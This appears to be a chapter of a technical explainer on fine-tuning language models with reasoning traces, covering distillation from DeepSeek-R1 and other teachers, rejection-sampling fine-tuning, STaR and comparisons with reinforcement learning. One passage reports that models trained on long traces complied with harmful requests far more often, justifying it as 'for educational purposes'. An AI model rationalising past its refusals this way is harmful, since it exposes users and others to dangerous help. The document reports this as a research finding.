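The human solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's but much less useful. As in the smaller models, wrong answers did no harm when the model-written reasoning around them was good. When a model edited the human solutions, their score doubled even though their length fell by more than half, so they did not need to be longer to improve.

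Du and colleagues tried several changes to find out what was missing. They added headings such as "But wait..." to mark a mistake or obstacle, and in the third version they had the volunteers try simple cases first. Neither change helped. They then noticed that people tend to solve a problem before writing it up, so conclusions appear before the steps that led to them. The fourth version put the steps in the order in which someone might have discovered them, but the model's single-attempt accuracy stayed below what it had reached with the first version. They suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much for a model to learn from 50 examples. They could have tested this with 50 solutions by one person, but did not.

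The comparison also mixes two differences, because QwQ's solutions are both model-written and from a reasoning model. A student trained on solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, scored 12.3% on single attempts and 14.8% by majority vote, although it trained on 2,499 of them. Students trained on the human solutions were right less often on single attempts, but about as often by majority vote.

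Even QwQ's traces had a limited effect on smaller models. When Du and colleagues repeated the training with the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, neither clearly beat the 11.7% that a specialised mathematics model scored without such training.

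## Traces from another model: when imitation works and when it harms

Training on fifty of QwQ's traces did little to improve Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek had far more success training Qwen models of the same sizes on about 800,000 samples from its own reasoning model, R1. Its results, published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), are the best evidence against the simple claim that a model cannot learn to reason from text it would never have written.

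DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train a model with 671 billion parameters, mostly on problems whose answers a program could check. It then sampled several solutions to each problem from a checkpoint of this model and kept the correct ones, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples, and the company added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The mathematics samples averaged 6,094 tokens, nearly 40 times the length of the human algebra solutions in the earlier comparison with GPT-4.

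DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen and two Llama models on this collection, without also training them with reinforcement learning. The tests in the table are AIME, a hard American school competition; MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems; GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
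|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B, R1 traces | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B, R1 traces | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B, R1 traces | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B, R1 traces | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B, R1 traces | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B, R1 traces | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
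| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics, though not at science or programming. The last row most clearly contradicts the view that on-policy data is always better. Qwen2.5-32B, which DeepSeek trained on the model's own attempts for more than 10,000 steps, scored 26 points lower on AIME than a model of the same size trained on R1's traces. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the text came from, because R1's traces contain the results of reinforcement learning on a much larger model. But it shows that a capable teacher can help a student more than practice on its own prefixes.

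### What long traces contain

One of DeepSeek's mathematics samples concerns positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to 17. $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of the sum of $\sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$ for $k$ from 1 to $n$, and the task is to find the $n$ for which $S_n$ is a whole number.

The trace begins with a geometrical picture, in which each square root is the long side of a right-angled triangle. It then switches to calculus and arrives at

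$$S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$$

The next line is "Wait, that seems too simplified", followed by a review of the steps so far. If $S_n$ is a whole number $m$, then $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$. The trace works through 17 × 17, which fails because $n$ would be zero, and then 1 × 289, which gives $m = 145$ and $n = 12$. Before giving the answer, it puts 12 back into the formula and confirms that 21,025 is the square of 145.

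The tidy solution written for the reader comes after all this and omits the doubt and the review, as a textbook would. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that human solutions often leave out reflection and verification.

Long traces can therefore show how to search for an approach and recover from mistakes, which short expert solutions do not. DeepSeek checked that the answer was correct but did not require every step to be, so a trace could include a mistake and its correction. The student still learns from prefixes it did not write, but some of them contain mistakes it has to recover from, which makes them more like the prefixes it will produce itself.

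Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested the value of this exploratory part by removing it. They had Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 mathematics problems and kept the solutions with correct answers as the first training set. For the second, they deleted the thinking from these solutions and left only the tidy solution at the end. The third paired the same problems with reference solutions from NuminaMath, which are short and of mixed quality. The fourth contained long traces for Countdown, an arithmetic game. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

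| Training text | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Long traces | 95.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| Same solutions without the thinking | 82.4% | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% |
| Long Countdown traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% |

Countdown uses only basic arithmetic, yet training on its traces raised the AIME score by 27 points, compared with about two for tidy solutions to real mathematics problems. The model can't have learned competition mathematics from Countdown, so it must have learned, or started to use, a method of trying things, checking them and going back. However, deleting the thinking also removed most of the tokens, so this experiment can't show how much of the gain came from checking and how much from having more room to calculate.

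Countdown traces helped InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that is worse at reasoning, much less. Its AIME score rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%, compared with 16.7% after training on the long mathematics traces. Learning to search is probably of little use to a model that lacks the mathematical knowledge it would have to search through.

### Enough training and a capable student

Ren, Wang and colleagues investigated why earlier studies had found that reasoning SFT improves performance in the subject of the training problems but little elsewhere. They got the same result when they trained the 14-billion-parameter model for one pass through the long mathematics traces. Mathematics scores rose substantially, but science and programming scores rose little, and instruction following got worse.

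When training continued for eight passes, most of the scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and finished above their starting values. The model's answers grew sharply longer early in training, when it kept exploring unproductive paths, and became shorter again as accuracy improved. The model seems to have learned to imitate the form of a long trace before it could use one well.

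Repeating examples helped more than seeing many different ones. With equal numbers of updates and examples per update, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME, while one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0%. A developer who tests after brief training may therefore mistake a temporary dip for lasting harm. Training can also go on too long, as sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate lowered even the mathematics scores.

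Of four Qwen3 models trained on the same traces, the one with 14 billion parameters improved broadly, while those with 4 and 8 billion improved less. Even with longer training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse on every test, including mathematics, and its answers stayed long.

That seems to contradict DeepSeek's success with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. One likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek used about 40 times as many samples. Ren, Wang and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which training on a limited number of long traces made models wordier and less accurate, and training on a larger number restored their accuracy. The two small models were also trained differently before fine-tuning on traces, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference.

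Replacing Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher gave similar results in this study, even though R1 comes from another model family. SFT on the long traces also did better on all five reasoning tests than GRPO, the on-policy method used in the maze experiments. Both methods used the same problems and the same number of updates, but not the same amount of computing power.

Models trained on long traces complied with harmful requests much more often than before, which reasoning tests do not measure. Training on the same solutions without the thinking did much less damage. Those trained on long traces often justified complying with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Ren, Wang and colleagues found this kind of rationalisation in 67.3% of responses after training on long traces, 31.0% after training without the thinking, and 6.3% before training. They suggest that a model taught to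 work around obstacles may treat its own refusals as obstacles. None of the training problems involved harmful requests, so a developer who fine-tunes on mathematics alone would still need to retest refusals.

### The same traces can help one student and harm another

Small models have difficulty learning from strong teachers, a problem researchers call the learnability gap (Li and colleagues, 2025, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*). Size is only part of the difficulty. In *Beyond Templates*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on two collections of solutions: QwQ's long traces for 5,383 MATH problems, and LIMO, a set of 817 carefully selected mathematics solutions. The figures are averages over five tests.

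| Student | Untrained | QwQ traces | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.9% | 22.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.7% | 47.1% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3B | 26.9% | 33.7% | 21.4% |

The QwQ traces lowered the larger Qwen model's average by almost five points but raised the average of a Llama model of the same size by almost seven. LIMO had the opposite effect on these two models. Too little training probably doesn't explain these results, because the researchers trained for 15 passes and used the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. Most of Llama's gain came from GSM8K, where it rose from 38.4% to 67.7%, but it lost nine points on a test of general scientific knowledge.

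Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Hint Tuning*, where they fine-tuned four reasoning models on R1's solutions to 1,000 difficult problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 59.3% to 51.4%, while the other three models, which DeepSeek had already trained on R1's traces, improved by between three and six points. These three had already learned R1's style, which fits the idea that traces help more when they are close to what the model would write itself. But training on R1's traces also shortened the Qwen model's answers by 40% and hardly changed the length of the others', so the Qwen model may have lost accuracy because it stopped reasoning too soon.

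The paper's direct comparison of self-written traces with R1's is weak evidence that self-written traces are better. Hint Tuning trains a reasoning model to write less on easy problems by cutting its training traces down to the part that a non-reasoning model needs to succeed. With the model's own traces, the method scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT, another competition. With R1's traces, it scored 43.3% and 26.7%. Each test has 30 problems, so the differences are two problems and eight. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the same method with self-written traces scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT, so its HMMT score differed by about 20 points between the two evaluations.

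*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports a larger contrast. Motif Technologies, an AI company, was preparing a model with 12.7 billion parameters for reinforcement learning. The model scored 51.8% on LiveCodeBench before the company added model-written traces to its training. Traces from Seed-OSS-36B raised the score to 63.7%, and traces from OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 33.9%. The company hypothesizes that the OpenAI model reasons in steps of a different size and complexity from the student's, but it did not measure this. The result fits Yang and colleagues' distances, in which a smaller gpt-oss model was the farthest teacher, though their student was a Qwen model.

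### Tokens the student would hardly ever write

*In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) looked for the cause of the harm in individual tokens. The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and the problems were the same 1,000 difficult ones that Fan and colleagues used. The student gave 6.7% of the tokens in R1's solutions a probability below 1%. In a trace of 6,000 tokens, that is about 400 places where the student would almost never have continued as R1 did.

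To remove such tokens, the researchers had a teacher and the student write new traces together, a method they call reverse speculative decoding. It works as follows:

1. The teacher proposes the next token.
2. If the student gives that token a probability of at least 1%, it goes into the trace.
3. Otherwise the student draws a token from its own probabilities, and that one goes in instead.
4. The teacher continues from the new prefix, whoever wrote it.

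The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces. It solved 234 of the problems alone and 180 of those together with the student. For the other problems, the researchers trained the student on only the first 128 tokens of an attempt. They also tried thresholds other than 1%, and reversed the roles so that the student proposed tokens and the teacher approved them.

| Source of the traces | Tokens below 1% probability | Student's average score |
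|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 25.95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.70% | 20.64% |
| 7B teacher alone | 2.98% | 20.34% |
| Student proposes, teacher approves | 0.72% | 20.88% |
| Teacher proposes, 0.3% threshold | 2.02% | 24.45% |
| Teacher proposes, 1% threshold | 0.09% | 27.21% |
| Teacher proposes, 10% threshold | 0.06% | 26.41% |
| Student alone | 0.00% | 25.80% |

Kim and colleagues call the share of these tokens the strongest predictor of failure that they found. All the traces that raised the student's score had very few of them. But the harm was not proportional to the count, since the 7B teacher's traces had less than half as many as R1's and did just as much damage. The student's own traces had none and did not improve its score, presumably because they showed only what it could already do.

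More than half of the drop in the student's average score after learning from R1 comes from one test, GPQA Diamond. Its score there fell from 24.8% to 12.9%, while guessing would give 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the student often failed to give an answer, and Kim and colleagues confirm that it often ran out of tokens on GPQA. The same test accounts for the whole drop after training on traces that the student proposed and the teacher approved. On the other three tests, the student did about as well after learning from those traces as before.

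Small models that learn from long traces often fail by getting stuck in repetition. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that repetition caused more than 60% of the failures of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek traces. A test that counts only correct answers does not distinguish endless repetition from a step that is too hard to follow. However, R1's traces also lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter student's MATH-500 score by seven points, so the damage was not confined to one test.

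The benefit of the jointly written traces is less certain than the harm of the others. With the 1% threshold, the student solved only four more of the 500 MATH problems than it had before training. The traces also did not help other models, including larger ones in the same family. When the researchers repeated the process with the newly trained student, performance got worse.

*Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, a later description of the method, reports a larger gain for the same student, from 24.6% to 29.7% on seven tests. Leaving improbable tokens out of the loss worked less well than replacing them while the trace was being written. Both methods spare the student from learning to predict those tokens, but replacement also changes the prefix, so that everything afterwards follows from text the student could have produced. This is modest but direct support for the view that improbable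 tokens do harm through the prefix, and not only because the student has to learn to predict them.

### Why another model's chat answers can lower mathematics scores

All these experiments used traces for reasoning problems, so any harm from an unfamiliar style was mixed with the effects of what the student learned about the subject. The 2026 study that included the pirate experiment avoided this by training models on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts. The students learned essentially no mathematics from these answers, and removing the few simple sums among the prompts made no difference.

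The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge mostly held up, but some students did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which require long written solutions. The loss was larger on the harder levels of MATH. The researchers considered four explanations.

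The weakness of the teachers does not seem to fully explain the harm. A line fitted through the results predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally able, and Qwen models got worse at mathematics after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both stronger. Weaker teachers did tend to do more damage, but much of that trend came from the Llama models in the comparison.

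The damage was only weakly related to the perplexity of a teacher's answers, another possible cause. Training on text to which a model assigns very low probability might push its weights in erratic directions, but lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had higher perplexity than its chat answers and did much less harm.

The researchers tested whether training simply added noise to the weights, which should make the student worse in every context. They mixed two kinds of training example, labelled "mode A" or "mode B" in the prompt. Afterwards the students were worse in mode B but as good as before in mode A. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, this separation between modes held for two Qwen models but not for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

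The researchers favour the explanation that the student adopts the teacher's way of reasoning but is bad at using it. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out their mathematics with headings and formulas, but largely stopped doing so after training on a small Llama model's chat answers. The best evidence is that the loss could be reversed quickly. The researchers took students that had learned from the small Llama model and briefly trained them on chat answers the students had written before that training. This usually restored most of their mathematical performance, although the answers had nothing to do with the tests, so the students had probably not lost the underlying ability.

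The altered Qwen model also recovered when the researchers supplied the first part of a solution written by the original Qwen model, and it did so much faster than Llama models improved with the same help. In another test, the researchers trained reasoning models on another model's answers with thinking switched off, then switched it on for the mathematics problems. Performance fell less in these models, which is consistent with the damage coming from changes to the style of the written reasoning, since this training had not touched it. The harmless pirate-style training also fits this explanation, because it changed the models' vocabulary but let them solve problems in their own way.

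The researchers describe each piece of evidence as weak but find the combination convincing. The change of style may not explain all of the loss. When they gave the students up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap to the original model narrowed but did not close, and reinforcement learning did not reliably restore performance. They also tried to prevent the change of style by showing examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training, which worked for some students but not others.

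The style explanation may also account for DeepSeek's success. The chat answers taught the students a new style but gave them no training in using it for mathematics. DeepSeek's students trained on about 600,000 reasoning problems solved in the new style, which may have been enough for them to learn to use it well. The dip and recovery that Ren, Wang and colleagues observed would then be the period after a model has lost its old style and before it can use the new one well.

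### Predicting which traces will work

Perplexity, the obvious measure to check before training, does not reliably show whether a set of traces suits a student. The number lists had high perplexity but did little harm. Chandra and colleagues' fully flawed solutions had about the same loss as correct ones but ruined the student's performance. The student's own traces have very low perplexity by construction, yet they did not help the model with 0.6 billion parameters.

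Perplexity can mislead partly because it is an average. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a student gives 99 of every 100 tokens in a trace a probability of 0.8 and the remaining one a probability of 0.001. The trace's perplexity is 1.34. Another trace, in which every token has a probability of 0.7, has a perplexity of 1.43. The first trace looks closer to the student, even though about one token in every hundred is one the student would almost never produce.

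Counting very improbable tokens exposes such steps, and the student has to process the trace only once. Kim and colleagues' evidence suggests that a high count is a useful warning, at least for very small models. A low count is only weak evidence that a trace is useful, since it doesn't measure whether the student can learn anything from it.

The measure with the best claim to predict success is the student's own success rate when it continues from the teacher's steps. Wu and colleagues call this adaptability. After each step $s_t$ of an expert's solution, the student finishes the problem $N$ times, and the score is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer $a^*$:

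$$f_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[a_i = a^*\right]$$

In the pen problem, a student given "20 × 17 = 340" might go on to reach 343 nine times out of ten. Given "23 × 17 −", which leaves out the product, it might succeed only two times out of ten. A drop like this shows where the expert's solution stops helping this student, which perplexity and a count of improbable tokens can't show.

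Wu and colleagues used the score to decide how much of each expert solution to keep. They kept the expert's steps until adaptability dropped sharply, then had the student reach the correct answer on its own. In all six combinations of student and dataset, training on the resulting traces gave a higher average than either no training or training on the unaltered solutions. For the larger Qwen model, the gain from LIMO rose from half a point to five points. These improvements can't all be attributed to the score, because the adapted traces also contain more of the student's own writing and leave out problems for which it found no path to the correct answer. Computing the score takes a lot of compute, because the student has to attempt each problem many times at every step. The score also counts only correct answers, so a student that reaches them through invalid reasoning will score well.

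Measurements of the student taken before training cannot predict how it will change during training. A trial run on part of the data is a more direct test, but Ren, Wang and colleagues' results show that it can mislead if it ends too early. If the student's answers have grown much longer and its accuracy has dropped, accuracy may still recover with more training. The trial should make several passes through the data and continue until the answers get shorter again. If they never do, as happened with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the traces are probably wrong for that student.

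## Training on samples that pass a check

If the student writes its own training traces, a developer need not test whether they suit it. Some of its solutions will be wrong, so a program checks the answers and discards the failures before fine-tuning. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and it requires problems with known answers but no expert solutions. One round works as follows:

1. Sample $k$ solutions to each problem from the model.
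2. Compare each final answer with the known one, or run tests if the solution is a program, and discard the failures.
3. Remove duplicates. Some versions also limit how many solutions one problem can contribute.
4. Fine-tune on the remaining solutions with the ordinary SFT loss.
5. Stop there, or sample new solutions from the new model and repeat.

Suppose a model tries the pen problem eight times and reaches 343 five times. Three of those solutions split 23 into 20 and 3 with identical equations, one splits 17 into 10 and 7, and one calculates 25 × 17 and subtracts 2 × 17. Removing duplicates leaves three traces. The check rejects an attempt that contains "3 × 17 = 41" and ends in 333, but accepts one in which the model notices the slip and writes "no, that is 51". Accepted samples can therefore show the model recovering from its own mistakes, which flawless expert traces cannot do.

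Versions of the method differ in who writes the samples and which model learns from them.

| Variant | Writer of the samples | On-policy for how long |
|---|---|---|
| One round | The model itself | The first update |
| Repeated rounds, continuing from the latest model | The latest model | The first update of each round |
| Repeated rounds, restarting from the original model | The latest model | The first update of the first round |
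| Rejection-sampled distillation | A teacher | Never |

The last variant is distillation with a filter, which is how DeepSeek made its distilled models. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) calls this "rejection fine-tuning", and there a teacher such as GPT-4 writes the solutions, so readers can't tell from the name alone whose text a model learned from.

Restarting from the original model limits drift, but from the second round on, it means training that model on text written by its improved successor. Developers still do this. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, restarts from the same checkpoint each round and adds the new verified runs to the earlier ones. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) first improves a model with reinforcement learning, then samples four solutions per problem from it and trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the roughly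 one million traces that pass its filters.

### The first update is a policy-gradient step

Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the check accepts solution $y$ to problem $x$, and 0 if it does not. The model's success rate on the problem is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is its gradient. Because $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient is an average over the model's own samples:

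$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

With $k$ samples, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Rejected samples have a reward of 0, so their terms drop out. The remaining terms are, up to a scale factor, the step that SFT would take on the accepted samples. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues pointed out this connection in *STaR* (2022). Zhao, Chen and colleagues reached it in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) by starting from GRPO and removing parts until only SFT on accepted samples remained.

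The match is exact only if the samples are drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities and every accepted copy counts. Removing duplicates changes the step, because a solution the model wrote thirty times then counts only once.

After the first update, the model has new weights but the samples still come from the old ones, $\theta_{\text{old}}$. A correct estimate would now multiply each sample by the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)$, and SFT leaves this out. According to a proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), SFT on accepted samples then maximises a lower bound on the success rate. The proof uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$:

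$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)}\, r\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}\left[r\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Only the $\log \pi_\theta$ term on the right-hand side depends on the new weights, and it is the SFT objective. The two sides are equal before the first update but diverge as the model changes, so the bound becomes a less accurate estimate of the success rate the longer training reuses the same samples.

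If training continued until the model fitted the accepted samples perfectly, it would reproduce its old distribution with the failures removed. Suppose the model originally splits 23 in 30% of its attempts at the pen problem, splits 17 in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. After one such round with duplicates kept, it would split 23 in 75% of attempts and 17 in 25%, so it would always succeed but still use the first method three times as often as the second.

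*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradient of SFT on an expert's solution with the policy gradient. In reinforcement learning, a trace affects the update in proportion to how often the model writes it, but in SFT an expert's trace has its full effect however rarely the model would write it. An expert's trace that the model would produce once in a million attempts therefore gets a million times the weight it would have in reinforcement learning.

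### From STaR to repeated rounds

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and about ten worked examples in its prompt. The model attempted each question once, always choosing the most probable token. Zelikman and colleagues kept the attempts with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising.

The loop stalls when the model solves no new problems, because failures provide no training signal. The researchers therefore marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify it. If the justification ended in that answer, they added it to the training set with the hint removed from the prompt. They call this rationalisation. These traces are off-policy because the model saw the answer when it wrote them.

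| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give only the answer | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, after fine-tuning to give only the answer. Hints added little on GSM8K, where they supplied traces for only 0.5% of the training problems. They helped more with addition, where one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. GPT-2, a smaller model, could not begin to improve this way, even in arithmetic.

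Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used a single round with many more samples. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human solutions to GSM8K, then drew 100 solutions per problem from each model. A program rejected solutions with wrong answers or wrong calculations and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then trained the original models on the human solutions and the new ones together.

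| Model | Human solutions only | With own samples | Correct samples per problem | Distinct samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct solutions but the fewest distinct ones, and it did not improve after training on them. Keeping the duplicates gave similar accuracy to removing them, so the number of distinct solutions seems to matter more than the total.

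Google DeepMind's ReST-EM repeats the round of sampling, checking and fine-tuning, and uses no human solutions for training. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied it to PaLM 2 models, with 32 samples per MATH problem and 64 per programming problem. The larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so fresh samples from the updated model helped slightly more than a larger batch from the original. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy fell in the second. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the programming training set had only 2,342 problems.

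They also trained one copy of the model on a single human solution to each of about 5,000 MATH problems, and another copy on a single self-written solution to each. The copy trained on self-written solutions was more accurate. Chandra's and Qian's teams later found similar results with small models.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a model's own solutions work better because they are closer to its distribution. That doesn't fully explain their other experiment, in which the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's filtered solutions than from its own, probably because the larger one had solved more of the training problems.

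### What sampling can reach

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 | Samples needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | 4 |
| 2% | 73% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 6,932 |

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, 64 samples will usually include at least one accepted trace to train on. If its success rate is 0.01%, drawing 64 samples for each of 1,000 problems can be expected to produce only about six accepted solutions from 64,000 attempts.

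The same calculation applies to a method, even on a problem the model usually solves. Suppose a model solves the pen problem in 90% of its attempts, nearly always by splitting a number, and uses the digit-by-digit method once in 10,000. About 58 of 64 samples will pass, but the chance that any of them uses the digit-by-digit method is under 1%. If one did, the check would treat it like any other sample, though removing duplicates would increase its share of the training set. Rejection sampling therefore cannot teach a method the model almost never uses, however often it gets the right answer.

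A rare procedure can become more common in a model's samples during training if the problems range from easy to hard. Without hints, STaR's model learned addition in stages. It was generally poor at adding numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter. Once it had learned one length, it could sometimes solve the next.

A few demonstrations can also make a skill learnable through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the earlier SFT data included chains of two. Without any chains in the SFT data, it produced no improvement, even though the model could do the separate parts. The paper cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had, so demonstrations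 may not always be necessary.

Hints and teacher-written samples are other ways around the limit, but they make the data off-policy. A developer can also give the model a complete reference solution to rewrite, which reveals much more than STaR's hint.

### Filtered samples against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own attempts, but it draws new ones throughout training and usually learns from failures too. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much these differences matter. Their version of rejection sampling, RAFT, drew four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, trained on the correct ones and then sampled again from the updated model. RAFT++ also weighted each token by the probability ratio that SFT leaves out, and limited, or "clipped", how much that weight could affect an update. PPO is an older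 reinforcement-learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT came within four points of GRPO, and correcting for the age of the samples closed most of the gap. Learning from failures added little here. A simpler method, which gave wrong answers a reward of −1, even improved when the researchers dropped problems on which every attempt had failed. Such problems don't affect GRPO's training, because it scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem, and these all received the same reward.

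Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap when data were scarce. The task was to take a range of whole numbers, filter and transform them in several steps, and report a result such as their count or median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 73 problems that it had solved one to seven times in eight attempts.

| Method | Times it drew samples | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
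| None | – | 67.3% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 1 | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 3 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 300 | 77.8% |

One round did not help, although Chaudhry tried nine combinations of training settings for it and only one for GRPO. Three rounds gained 3.2 points, about 30% of GRPO's lead. That gain is uncertain because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The rest of GRPO's lead could come from more frequent sampling, learning from failures or a higher learning rate, since the experiment did not separate them.

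The two studies are compatible. Xiong and colleagues drew problems from a pool of about 860,000 and replaced their samples constantly, whereas Chaudhry's single-round model made several passes over samples from a few dozen problems. Rejection sampling seems to come close to the results of reinforcement learning when, like reinforcement learning, it uses many problems and resamples often.

GRPO did not get past the coverage limit in Chaudhry's experiment either. With 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98 at least once, while the GRPO models averaged about 96. GRPO had taught the model to reliably solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally. But the test could show almost no new ability, because the untrained model had left only two problems unsolved. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the larger PaLM 2 model solved more problems after ReST-EM however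 many attempts it had, and the gain was usually biggest with one attempt.

Some of the apparent progress may also come from formatting. When Chaudhry rewarded a model for finishing with an explicit answer, right or wrong, its average accuracy over eight random samples rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. One round of rejection sampling raised it only to between 51% and 54%. The accuracies in the table are safer evidence because they were measured by always choosing the model's most probable next token. The format reward lowered accuracy measured this way.

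### Right answers from wrong steps

A model might write "3 × 17 = 41, 340 + 41 = 391" and go on to reach the correct answer, 343. The two mistakes cancel, so the trace passes a check of the final answer. It would fail Yuan and colleagues' check of each calculation, but a trace with correct arithmetic would pass that check even if its reasoning did not fit the problem.

The easier an answer is to guess, the more traces with faulty reasoning pass the check. Random guessing is right about 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and half the time on yes-or-no questions. Zelikman and colleagues list questions with few possible answers as a weakness of STaR and offer no filter for them. Mistral's own samples for ECQA, another multiple-choice set, had the same weakness.

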